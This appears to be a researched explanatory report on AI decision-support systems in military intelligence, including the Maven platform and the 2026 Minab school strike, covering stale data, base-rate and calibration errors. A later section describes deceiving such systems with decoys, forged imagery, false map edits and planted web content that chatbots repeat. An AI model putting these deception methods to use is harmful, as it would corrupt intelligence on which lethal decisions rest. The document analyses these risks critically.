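# Automated Decision Support in Military Intelligence and the Risk That Its Errors Lead to Conflict

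## From raw data to a decision to use force

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information or suggests actions for decision-makers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such software to find objects in satellite images, merge reports from many sources on one map, draft documents, and propose targets and the weapons to strike them. Computerised decision aids have existed for decades, for example in air defence. The older ones follow fixed rules, so a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) contrast them with newer systems that extract statistical patterns from large datasets and often produce outputs in ways that are hard to trace.

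Any such system is sometimes wrong. A wrong output does little harm in a database, but it becomes dangerous when an analyst repeats it, an official acts on it and another government responds. A false report on a Chinese ship and the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, both in 2026, raise that possibility.

### The path of one cargo record

In an invented case, a freighter leaves port with a manifest that lists forty crates of pumps, and a foreign intelligence agency obtains a copy, perhaps from an intercepted message or from a company that sells shipping data. The agency also has a satellite photograph of the ship and a log of its broadcast positions. This stage is called collection, and software has greatly widened it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that current systems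 take in sensor readings, imagery, intelligence reports and weather, as well as social media, purchased data feeds and military chat.

Processing makes this material usable. Software translates the manifest, finds the ship in the photograph, and matches names and numbers to link the document, picture and track to a single entry for the vessel. A wrong match attaches a genuine document to the wrong ship.

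An analyst then has to work out what the crates mean. Nadibaidze and colleagues classify the software that helps with this by whether it describes past data, makes a prediction or recommends an action. For the freighter, a description might be a list of its port calls. A prediction might be that it carries missile parts, because its route resembles those of known smugglers, and a recommendation might be to board it. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, is a real example of prediction. It reportedly analysed phone records from Pakistan and gave high scores to suspected couriers for terrorist groups.

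The analyst's conclusion goes into an intelligence report, a standard-format document that gives an agency's information or judgement to others who may act on it. Software increasingly drafts these reports. The US Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with an application on the Maven platform, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said a tool for spot reports (brief first accounts of an event) cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

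A commander or official then reads the report and decides whether to ignore the freighter, watch it, board it or attack it. Software can rank these options, pair a target with a weapon and, after a person approves, pass on the order. Maven already sends target data and fire orders to artillery units in this way. Most of the work is done earlier, though. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. They also found few details, as of September 2024, about the use of such systems at the strategic level, where governments choose between peace and war. Most reported examples came from lower levels of command.

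Finally, the other state reacts. If a navy boards the freighter, the government that owns the cargo learns of it through its own collection, processing and analysis. It receives a report of armed foreign sailors on its ship, without access to the manifest or the risk estimate behind the boarding. Planners can simulate how a rival will respond, but a separate CSET review of the limits of decision-support systems lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no system can fully remove.

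### Terms for errors and for escalation

A false positive is an output that reports a threat or target where none exists, as when the software flags a freighter for missile parts but the crates hold pumps. In warning systems, this is usually called a false alarm. A false negative is an output that misses a threat or target that is present, as when the software clears a freighter that does carry missile parts. How much weight a flag deserves depends partly on the base rate, the share of all examined cases in which the threat or target is present. If 10 of 10,000 freighters carry weapons, the base rate is one in a thousand.

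These terms describe outputs and data, whereas a misperception is a false belief that people hold about another state's capabilities, actions or intentions. For example, a cabinet may be convinced that a rival is arming an ally when the rival is selling pumps. A false positive doesn't become a misperception if an analyst rejects it, and a government can misperceive a rival even when its data are accurate.

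Escalation is a rise in the level of conflict, and writers on strategy divide it by what the people involved meant to do.

- **Deliberate escalation** is a rise that a government wants. It seizes three more ships to make its rival back down.
- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from deliberate acts whose effect on the other side the actor neither intended nor foresaw. The navy boards the freighter as a routine inspection, and the rival takes this for the start of a blockade and sends warships.
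- **Accidental escalation** follows from an event that nobody in command ordered, such as a gunner on the boarding vessel who fires by mistake.

False intelligence leads most naturally to inadvertent escalation, since everyone involved acts as they intend to, but on false information. It can also contribute to deliberate escalation, for example if a government escalates to stop a shipment that does not exist.

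### Classifiers, fusion platforms and language models

None of the software in the freighter's story is an autonomous weapon, which selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once a person has activated it. A decision-support system leaves the choice or the approval to a person and need not be connected to a weapon. Armed forces can combine the two, however, and Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that having a human in the process does not guarantee the quality of human judgement. They are even wary of the word "support", because it presumes that the software helps.

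In military intelligence, "AI" refers to several different kinds of program. An image classifier assigns a picture a label such as "tank" or "cargo ship", usually with a confidence score that may not match how often the label is right. A data-fusion platform combines many feeds, links the entries that seem to concern the same object and displays the result, but it does not recognise objects itself. A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, produces text such as summaries, translations, draft reports and answers to questions.

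These systems also fail in different ways. A classifier may label a lorry as a missile launcher. A fusion platform may show an entry that was correct five years ago but no longer is, or record two ships as one. A language model may hallucinate, producing a false statement that reads as fluently as a true one. Someone who checks for one of these faults may well miss another, which matters because the main American product now combines all of these functions.

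### The Maven Smart System

That product began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have algorithms search drone video from the Middle East. By 2019 the footage exceeded 4 million hours, far more than analysts could watch. Thousands of people labelled and sorted data for the project, and within its first year it supported US intelligence units in operations against the Islamic State. The present Maven Smart System is a much broader platform that the government owns and the software company Palantir develops.

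*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the use of Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. It then identified targets and the friendly unit best placed to strike each one, and generated plans of attack that included the direction of approach and the munitions. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, has been part of the platform since late 2024. Users can ask for lists of, for example, radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The website of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gives a narrower, one-line description of Maven as a tactical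 platform that fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time.

Maven takes in intelligence reports, and staff now write some of their reports in it. The same platform can therefore hold both a claim and later documents that repeat it.

Maven has spread quickly. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, but by 2022 the corps had put Maven at the centre of its targeting. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted 20,000 active users by 2025. In September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said that month that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for data analysis (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A wider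 Marine Corps licence took effect on 1 October, opening Maven to every command in that service, including the reserves (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

### GenAI.mil and the strategy of January 2026

Most Pentagon staff instead access language models through GenAI.mil, an internal website. The department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that these versions are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the department intends its ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The site does not offer Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The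 Pentagon demanded the freedom to use the model for all lawful purposes, then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that this designation was illegal.

Officials have given different figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Harper (2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official. One week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the site, so the officials were presumably counting different things. By either figure, over half the workforce has used it. Mazol also said that the department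 would extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks, where they would be used on the intelligence in the freighter's story.

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the policy behind this growth in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 on the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the name President Trump gave the Defense Department by executive order. Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force and seven lead projects. One is GenAI.mil, which he wanted available at all classification levels. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A third, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.

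The memorandum is mostly about speed. New commercial models must reach users within 30 days of their public release, and an office that refuses a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas in which "blockers" had to be removed. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as their users intend. He asked for metrics on deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not on how often outputs are wrong.

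### Other armed forces

The public record outside the United States is uneven. Israel has adopted systems named Gospel and Lavender. According to press investigations, Gospel proposes buildings as targets and Lavender scores people. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cites the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* as reporting that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants informed Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians. For China, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe only experiments with strategic and tactical decision support, which are weaker evidence than combat use. NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025. In January 2025, India's defence ministry presented Sanjay, a system that merges inputs from ground and airborne sensors into one surveillance picture.

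### The case for speed and scale

The figure advocates cite most readily comes from a 2024 study of the XVIII Airborne Corps by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which concluded that, with Maven, 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco now use that ratio as the benchmark for what software could do elsewhere, for instance in ammunition supply. The comparison covers only headcount, not the rate of wrong targets in either year, and nineteen years of other changes in computing and communications separate the two teams.

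Terrill reports that officials claim to have used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign, or about one every three minutes. The same officials said the system processes about 6 million pages a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that such tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

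A better argument for this software than speed is that it could reduce errors. People working with slides and spreadsheets make mistakes too; US-led forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 without any such software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that air strike planning still runs on a 72-hour cycle and that different headquarters keep separate copies of the target lists. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list, another may keep using the old version. A single shared database would prevent that kind of mistake, and planners could use the hours it saves to review each plan more closely.

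It is uncertain whether commanders would spend the hours that way. The same authors warn that leaders may cut the people and the time for judgement because the software looks capable, and that AI does not speed up every step equally. A program can draft a report in 90 seconds, but a call to someone who has seen the cargo takes as long as before, so the pressure to save time falls on the checks. The Brennan Center adds that many claims about effectiveness remain untested and that the Pentagon has sharply cut its capacity to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians. When one platform with a shared database replaces eight, staff no longer have to reconcile eight versions of a record, but they also lose the chance to notice that one version differs from the others.

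## Outdated, missing and forged data

An error can enter a decision-support system before any model runs. Suppose the freighter changed hands two years ago, but the agency's entry, which was correct when an analyst typed it in, still names the old owner, a firm with ties to arms smugglers. A port register may already list the new owner, but nobody may have linked it to the agency's database. Data can also be missing. If the field for civilian passengers is blank, an analyst may have looked and found none, or nobody may have looked, and software that reads a blank as zero will record no passengers in both cases. An adversary can also plant a false record.

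A list that nobody updates becomes less accurate over time, even if nobody makes a new mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the buildings on a list change use each year. The share of entries still correct after t years is then 0.99^t. After ten years that is about 90 percent, so a list of 1,000 buildings would contain nearly 100 wrong entries. Many of the changes, such as a barracks becoming a depot, would make no difference to a planner, but the planner could not tell from the list which entries were wrong.

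Data fusion can make outdated entries harder to find. An entry usually has several dates: when a satellite took the picture, when an analyst interpreted it, and when someone last saved the file. A fusion platform merges the entries for one place into a single map symbol, which shows a category such as "naval facility". The dates and the source may stay in the original database or be several clicks away. A radar track from ten seconds ago and a building label from ten years ago then look equally recent. Even a visible date can mislead, because an analyst who corrects the spelling of a street gives the entry a new "last modified" date without looking at the building.

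Later steps reuse the label. If commanders ask for naval facilities, software that ranks sites by category puts an old naval facility as high as a new one, unless its designers built in a penalty for age. The site ends up on a ranked list with exact coordinates and a suggested weapon, which makes it look well checked. But its provenance, the record of where a claim came from and how people and software changed it along the way, has been lost.

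### The American target databases

The United States stores its records on foreign military sites in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. Each potential target has a number, and one agency is responsible for keeping the information under that number current, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an article by Bloomberg's reporters. At least two of the tools analysts use to write remarks on satellite images have historically had no link to it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised MIDB's "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. Its more automated successor, MARS,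 is years behind schedule, and the two now run side by side. A non-public targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authority for both target lists and no-strike lists.

Updating such records takes a lot of work. Former officials told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to fix it. Starting in 2017, analysts refreshed several thousand entries on North Korea with new satellite images and other intelligence, and the critical ones took more than a year.

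### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the country's most powerful armed force. Satellite images from 2013 show both inside one compound. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between them between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the school disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls turned blue and pink. The Post's analysts dated the separating wall to 2015 and found a play area in Google Earth imagery from 2017. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of a CNN report for the state news agency Xinhua, adds that an image from December 2025 shows many people apparently playing in the yard.

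It is unclear when the school opened, and the Post notes that it may still have had ties to the IRGC's navy. The Post cites experts who said that even being inside the compound would not have made the school a legitimate target.

People briefed on the Pentagon's inquiry told the Times that, despite these changes, the DIA still labelled the building as military in the data it sent to Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the war. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

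In 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst noted changes at the site, but in a tool that was not connected to the target database. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry. Targeting officials used images that were seven years old.

The age of those pictures can't be the whole explanation. A picture taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a later Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that a 2018 image already shows painted walls, a football pitch and markings for games on the ground. Either nobody looked closely at the picture, or people relied on the label to interpret it.

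In July CNN reported, citing three unnamed people, that the MIDB and MARS databases had both flagged records on Iranian targets as out of date and in need of a new check, and that senior commanders approved strikes regardless. Two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that analysts had too little time to update everything, so they started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left most fixed sites unverified. That order makes some sense because a record of a missile launcher can go stale within hours, but records of fixed sites can also become outdated when a building's use changes.

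The campaign began on Saturday, 28 February, and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45 local time, an hour after the first attacks. Staff had been phoning parents to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father who spoke to the Post with a government-linked media organisation present, gave a later time. He said he arrived around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first explosion threw him through the air. His sons, aged seven and eight, died. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, while Karyanipak said he heard three or four explosions.

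### The death toll

The figures differ, and most come from Iranian officials. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) contains the earliest detailed count and cites the news agency of Iran's judiciary. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) contains the most complete count, from the general prosecutor in Minab. CNN's report used a third set of figures, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes to Iranian state media.

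| Deaths | Origin of the figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| At least 110 children, 26 teachers, 4 parents | Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | Amnesty International |
| 168 people | Iranian authorities, March | Amnesty International |
| At least 175 people, many or most of them children | Iranian officials and state media, March | The New York Times, The Washington Post |
| 156 people, including 120 pupils | Prosecutor in Minab, early April | DeCamp |
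| Nearly 200 people, including an estimated 120 children | Bloomberg, June | Los Angeles Times |
| 168 children and 14 teachers | Iranian state media, as relayed in July | The New Arab, Aydogan |
| More than 150 people, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg, September | Los Angeles Times |

Some of these numbers contain errors. The judiciary reported "at least 110" children, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls makes 120. The figure of 168 children may well be the total of 168 people from March, mislabelled as children. The prosecutor's total of 156 matches its breakdown of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. This breakdown shows that the school, which many news reports called a "girls' school", also taught boys. Amnesty later used the same total. That total is probably the best available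 figure, although Bloomberg's count of children is slightly higher.

### The investigation

US investigators reached their main conclusion quickly. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military review had found US forces likely responsible for the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump nonetheless blamed Iran two days later, and in July he said nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Admiral Cooper, the head of Centcom, had meanwhile appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead a full inquiry, and the general submitted the results in April.

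The report is still secret, but officials involved in the inquiry described it to Bloomberg in September. They cited an accumulation of smaller failures: old intelligence, a rushed schedule, too much reliance on AI tools, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Centcom's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether such a review would have caught the mistake. It is also unclear whether Centcom used target vetting, an optional procedure in which officials examine disagreements about a target and any new images of it. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip that step for the opening day of a campaign.

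A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in the same month that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission, whose report is not binding, said that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence".

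In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold back the report on the Iran school strike until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The Pentagon had still not published it by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The war had begun an hour before the missiles hit, so this error did not start it. But O'Connor writes that the controversy over American use of AI has fed Iran's claim that the war is illegal.

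Public evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous officials supports part of this account. Commercial satellite images show that the school had been separate from the base for about a decade. A video verified by the Times and reviewed by eight munitions experts for the Post shows a Tomahawk, a missile that neither Iran nor Israel has, hitting the base next door on the same day.

The account of what went wrong inside the US military depends on anonymous sources, including for the DIA's label, the analyst's remark, the overridden warnings and the reliance on Maven. These sources may have reasons to blame another office, since Centcom can point to the DIA's data and the DIA can point to Centcom's duty to check it. Early versions also conflicted, with one person telling the Post that the building was on the list as a factory. There is also less independent evidence than the number of news reports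 suggests, because SAN, Xinhua, Aydogan and The New Arab all repeat CNN's single investigation. Still, outdated intelligence is the best supported of the internal findings, because the Times, CNN and Bloomberg each reported it as a cause from their own interviews and the satellite imagery is consistent with it.

### The dispute over AI's part

The Times, the Post and Bloomberg reported no evidence that Anthropic's Claude proposed the school as a target. The suspicion that it did is understandable, because Claude was part of Maven, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, when the school was hit. The Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the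 building hadn't already been on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

Maven's role is better documented. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign. In September, Bloomberg reported that the school's site was entered into Maven with its old IRGC label, along with other potential targets, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on such target lists had once taken staff hours but now took several minutes.

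In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably came from a common human error. By September, officials close to the inquiry included over-reliance on AI among the failures. Both statements can be true, because people let the record go out of date and the false label did not come from a model, but Maven then passed the label on at high speed. Some Centcom staff expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

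After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already found some. If so, such a check was technically possible, but the platform was used in the war without it.

Published accounts do not establish whether Maven users could see the warnings that CNN described in MIDB and MARS, but the Pentagon's unreleased report might. If users could see them, commanders knew that the records were old and took the risk, and the software matters much less. If Maven displayed the entry without the warnings, then fusing the data hid the record's age.

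It is also unclear whether the school would have survived a slower campaign. The Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999 came about in much the same way, long before Maven. The CIA gave the military a wrong target based on old maps, and the planners assumed that the agency had verified it. A slower process would have left more time for checks and probably produced fewer targets on the first day, but the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list, so planners might have kept this site anyway. The explanation that seems to fit Minab best on present evidence comes from Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error".

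### Decoys, planted data and forged images

No one tried to deceive the Americans about the school, but an adversary who wants to deceive them can exploit the same weak points without access to the software.

Decoys are the oldest method of deception. An inflatable tank with a heater inside can look real to both ordinary and infrared cameras, even when they are working correctly. A platform may then count images of the same decoy from two drones and a satellite as three separate confirmations. Adding a different kind of sensor is a better check than taking more pictures, because an inflatable that fools a camera may not fool radar. Ships can also deceive by broadcasting a false position, which would conflict with a photograph showing where the ship really is. If a fusion platform averages the two positions, or silently discards one, analysts won't see the contradiction that would have alerted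 them.

Planted data are false documents, posts or database entries that someone leaves where a collector will find them. Language models create more opportunities to plant data, because they are trained on large amounts of web text and many also search the web when they answer. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of ten chatbots on false claims from a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard built its questions around the false claims, so an ordinary user would see these claims far less often. But an analyst who asks about a disputed event in a war may ask that kind of question.

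A forger can also generate a whole satellite scene with an image model or alter a genuine image, for example by adding craters to a runway or erasing a fence. Most viewers have no second picture of the same place on the same day to compare it with. A government with its own satellites can take one, but journalists and smaller states depend on what they can buy or download. A series of images protects better against forgery than a single image. Reporters dated the changes at Minab from pictures taken over several years, and a forger would have had to alter all of them consistently.

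Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon announced a similar project in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab. But the public can suggest changes to Google Maps, so an adversary could try to protect a missile depot by marking it as a school.

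## Classification, rare events and false alarms

Classifiers can sort cargo records as well as pictures, for instance into "suspicious" and "ordinary", but they will mislabel some records even when every record is current and genuine. How far an analyst should trust a label often depends more on how rare the target is, which people tend to overlook, than on how good the classifier is.

### From features to a flag

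Suppose the agency that tracked the freighter wants to find weapons shipments among 100,000 cargo records. The software first turns each record into features, which are numbers or categories such as the declared weight, the ports visited, the hours without a broadcast position and the age of the company that booked the cargo. A model then combines these features into a score, say between 0 and 1. Developers train the model on past records for which they know the answer, adjusting it until most known smugglers score high and most other ships score low. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the software flags every record that scores above it. Analysts may never look at the rest.

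The score measures how closely a record resembles past cases, and no step in this process checks what is in the crates. A captain who switches off his transmitter because he fears pirates can therefore score as high as one who does it to hide a delivery.

Two rates describe how well the classifier works at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of real threats it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so there are fewer false alarms but more missed threats. Better features or more training data can reduce both kinds of error at once.

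The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. An office can tolerate many false alarms if it only has to open a file for each one, but a navy that has to send a ship each time cannot. In a crisis, the comparison is between the consequences of waiting and those of acting.

### The share of flags that are correct

Suppose 10 of the 100,000 records describe weapons shipments, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 real cases and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless records. Of the roughly 1,009 flags, 0.94 percent are correct.

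Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. The probability that a flagged record is a real case equals the probability that a record is both real and flagged, divided by the probability that it is flagged at all. With s for sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate, a record is real and flagged with probability s × b, and harmless and flagged with probability f × (1 − b). Therefore:

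share of flags that are correct = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

In this example, the probability that a flagged ship carries weapons is (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or about 0.0094. The 95 percent is the chance that a ship with weapons gets a flag, but people often mistake it for this probability.

The flag is still informative. Before it, the odds that a given record was a weapons shipment were 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 95, and makes them about 1 to 105. The result is low only because the starting odds were so low. The same classifier does much better where the target is more common:

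| Real cases among 100,000 records | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

A higher threshold also raises the share of flags that are correct, but the system then misses more weapons shipments. If the higher threshold cut sensitivity to 50 percent and the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent, then with the original 10 cases the system would produce 5 correct flags and 10 false ones. One flag in three would be correct, but half of the weapons shipments would go undetected.

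Overall accuracy, the figure most often quoted for software of this kind, is misleading when the event being sought is rare. The classifier in the example labels 99 percent of all records correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.99 percent of them.

War changes the base rate, and military planners already take this into account. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses why the US armed forces might accept more recognition errors in a Pacific sea battle than in a city. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, said she had heard the argument that merchant ships would have had time to leave, so nearly everything remaining in a given area of sea would be hostile. This is a sound use of Bayes' rule if the ships really have left. But the base rate is then an intelligence judgement, and if a fishing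 fleet has stayed behind, planners will trust the system's hostile flags far too much.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A score of "90%" beside a label means nine chances in ten, as an analyst would naturally assume, only if the model is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the outputs it scores at 90 percent are right. Developers can test this on cases with known answers by sorting the outputs into bands and comparing the average score in each band with the share that were correct. A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If it gave all 100,000 cargo records a score of 0.01 percent, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish one ship from another.

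Scores for rare targets are easily miscalibrated. Ten smugglers among 100,000 ships are too few to train a model on, so developers may build a training set in which half of the records are smugglers. Suppose a score of 90 percent is accurate on that set. The odds that a ship is a smuggler are 1 to 1 before scoring and 9 to 1 after, so the evidence behind the score multiplies the odds by nine. In the real shipping data the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by nine gives a probability of about 1 in 1,100, although the screen would still show 90 percent. Developers can correct the scores if they know the real base rate, but for secret arms shipments they can only estimate it.

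In late 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test in which an experimental target-recognition program was far more confident than accurate. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program had worked well under perfect conditions. Testers first had it search for one surface-to-surface missile in images from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. They then had it search for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but 90 percent confident, and he blamed the training data. His remarks don't give the number of images, so the 25 percent is a rough figure, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance unless the test was tiny.

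The wording on the screen can make this worse. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of presenting the same estimate. In one, the system displays a 90 percent chance of an uprising. In the other, it displays that unrest followed in 90 percent of the past cases in which observers saw the same three indicators. The second version gives an analyst reason to ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble the present one.

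### New terrain, weather and opponents

In the Air Force test, changing the viewing angle and the number of missiles was enough to cause errors. A classifier relies on whatever patterns separated the categories in its training data, including patterns unrelated to the target. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on sand, the model may depend partly on the contrast between dark metal and pale ground, which snow or mud will alter. New sensors, paint, camouflage and vehicle types can have similar effects.

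Probasco and colleagues call this a context shift and give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also cite civilian models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Users noticed some failures quickly because shelves were empty or deliveries were late, but an analyst whose classifier misses a hidden launcher may get no such signal.

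Maven ran into this problem in Ukraine in February 2022. Manson told Bateman that in the first days of the invasion its algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. US staff gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight, using the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv as training material. The software then started to find things. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gives a similar account and adds that the original training data came from American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East. Its source is another interview with Manson, so it does not independently confirm the first account.

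The episode also suggests that retraining can work quickly when there are many examples to photograph. A column of vehicles stuck on a road provides an unusually large number. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in the article on the Air Force test, said that this kind of brittleness comes from having too many images of one type and too few of others. Carmakers can fill such gaps by filming more streets, but nobody can photograph Chinese missile launchers at will from every angle. Developers therefore generate artificial images, which help only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

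Opponents also change their behaviour on purpose. If smugglers learn that ships with long gaps in their position broadcasts attract attention, they will keep their transmitters on. The classifier's sensitivity then drops, while honest captains with broken transmitters continue to trigger false alarms. Developers may not notice, because the classifier will still perform as well as before when tested on older data.

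### Published figures for military image recognition

Few accuracy figures for these systems are public, and most come from officials' remarks or news reports that omit test details. One of the earliest figures comes from Maven's first trials in combat. A week after the trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites the news site Defense One.

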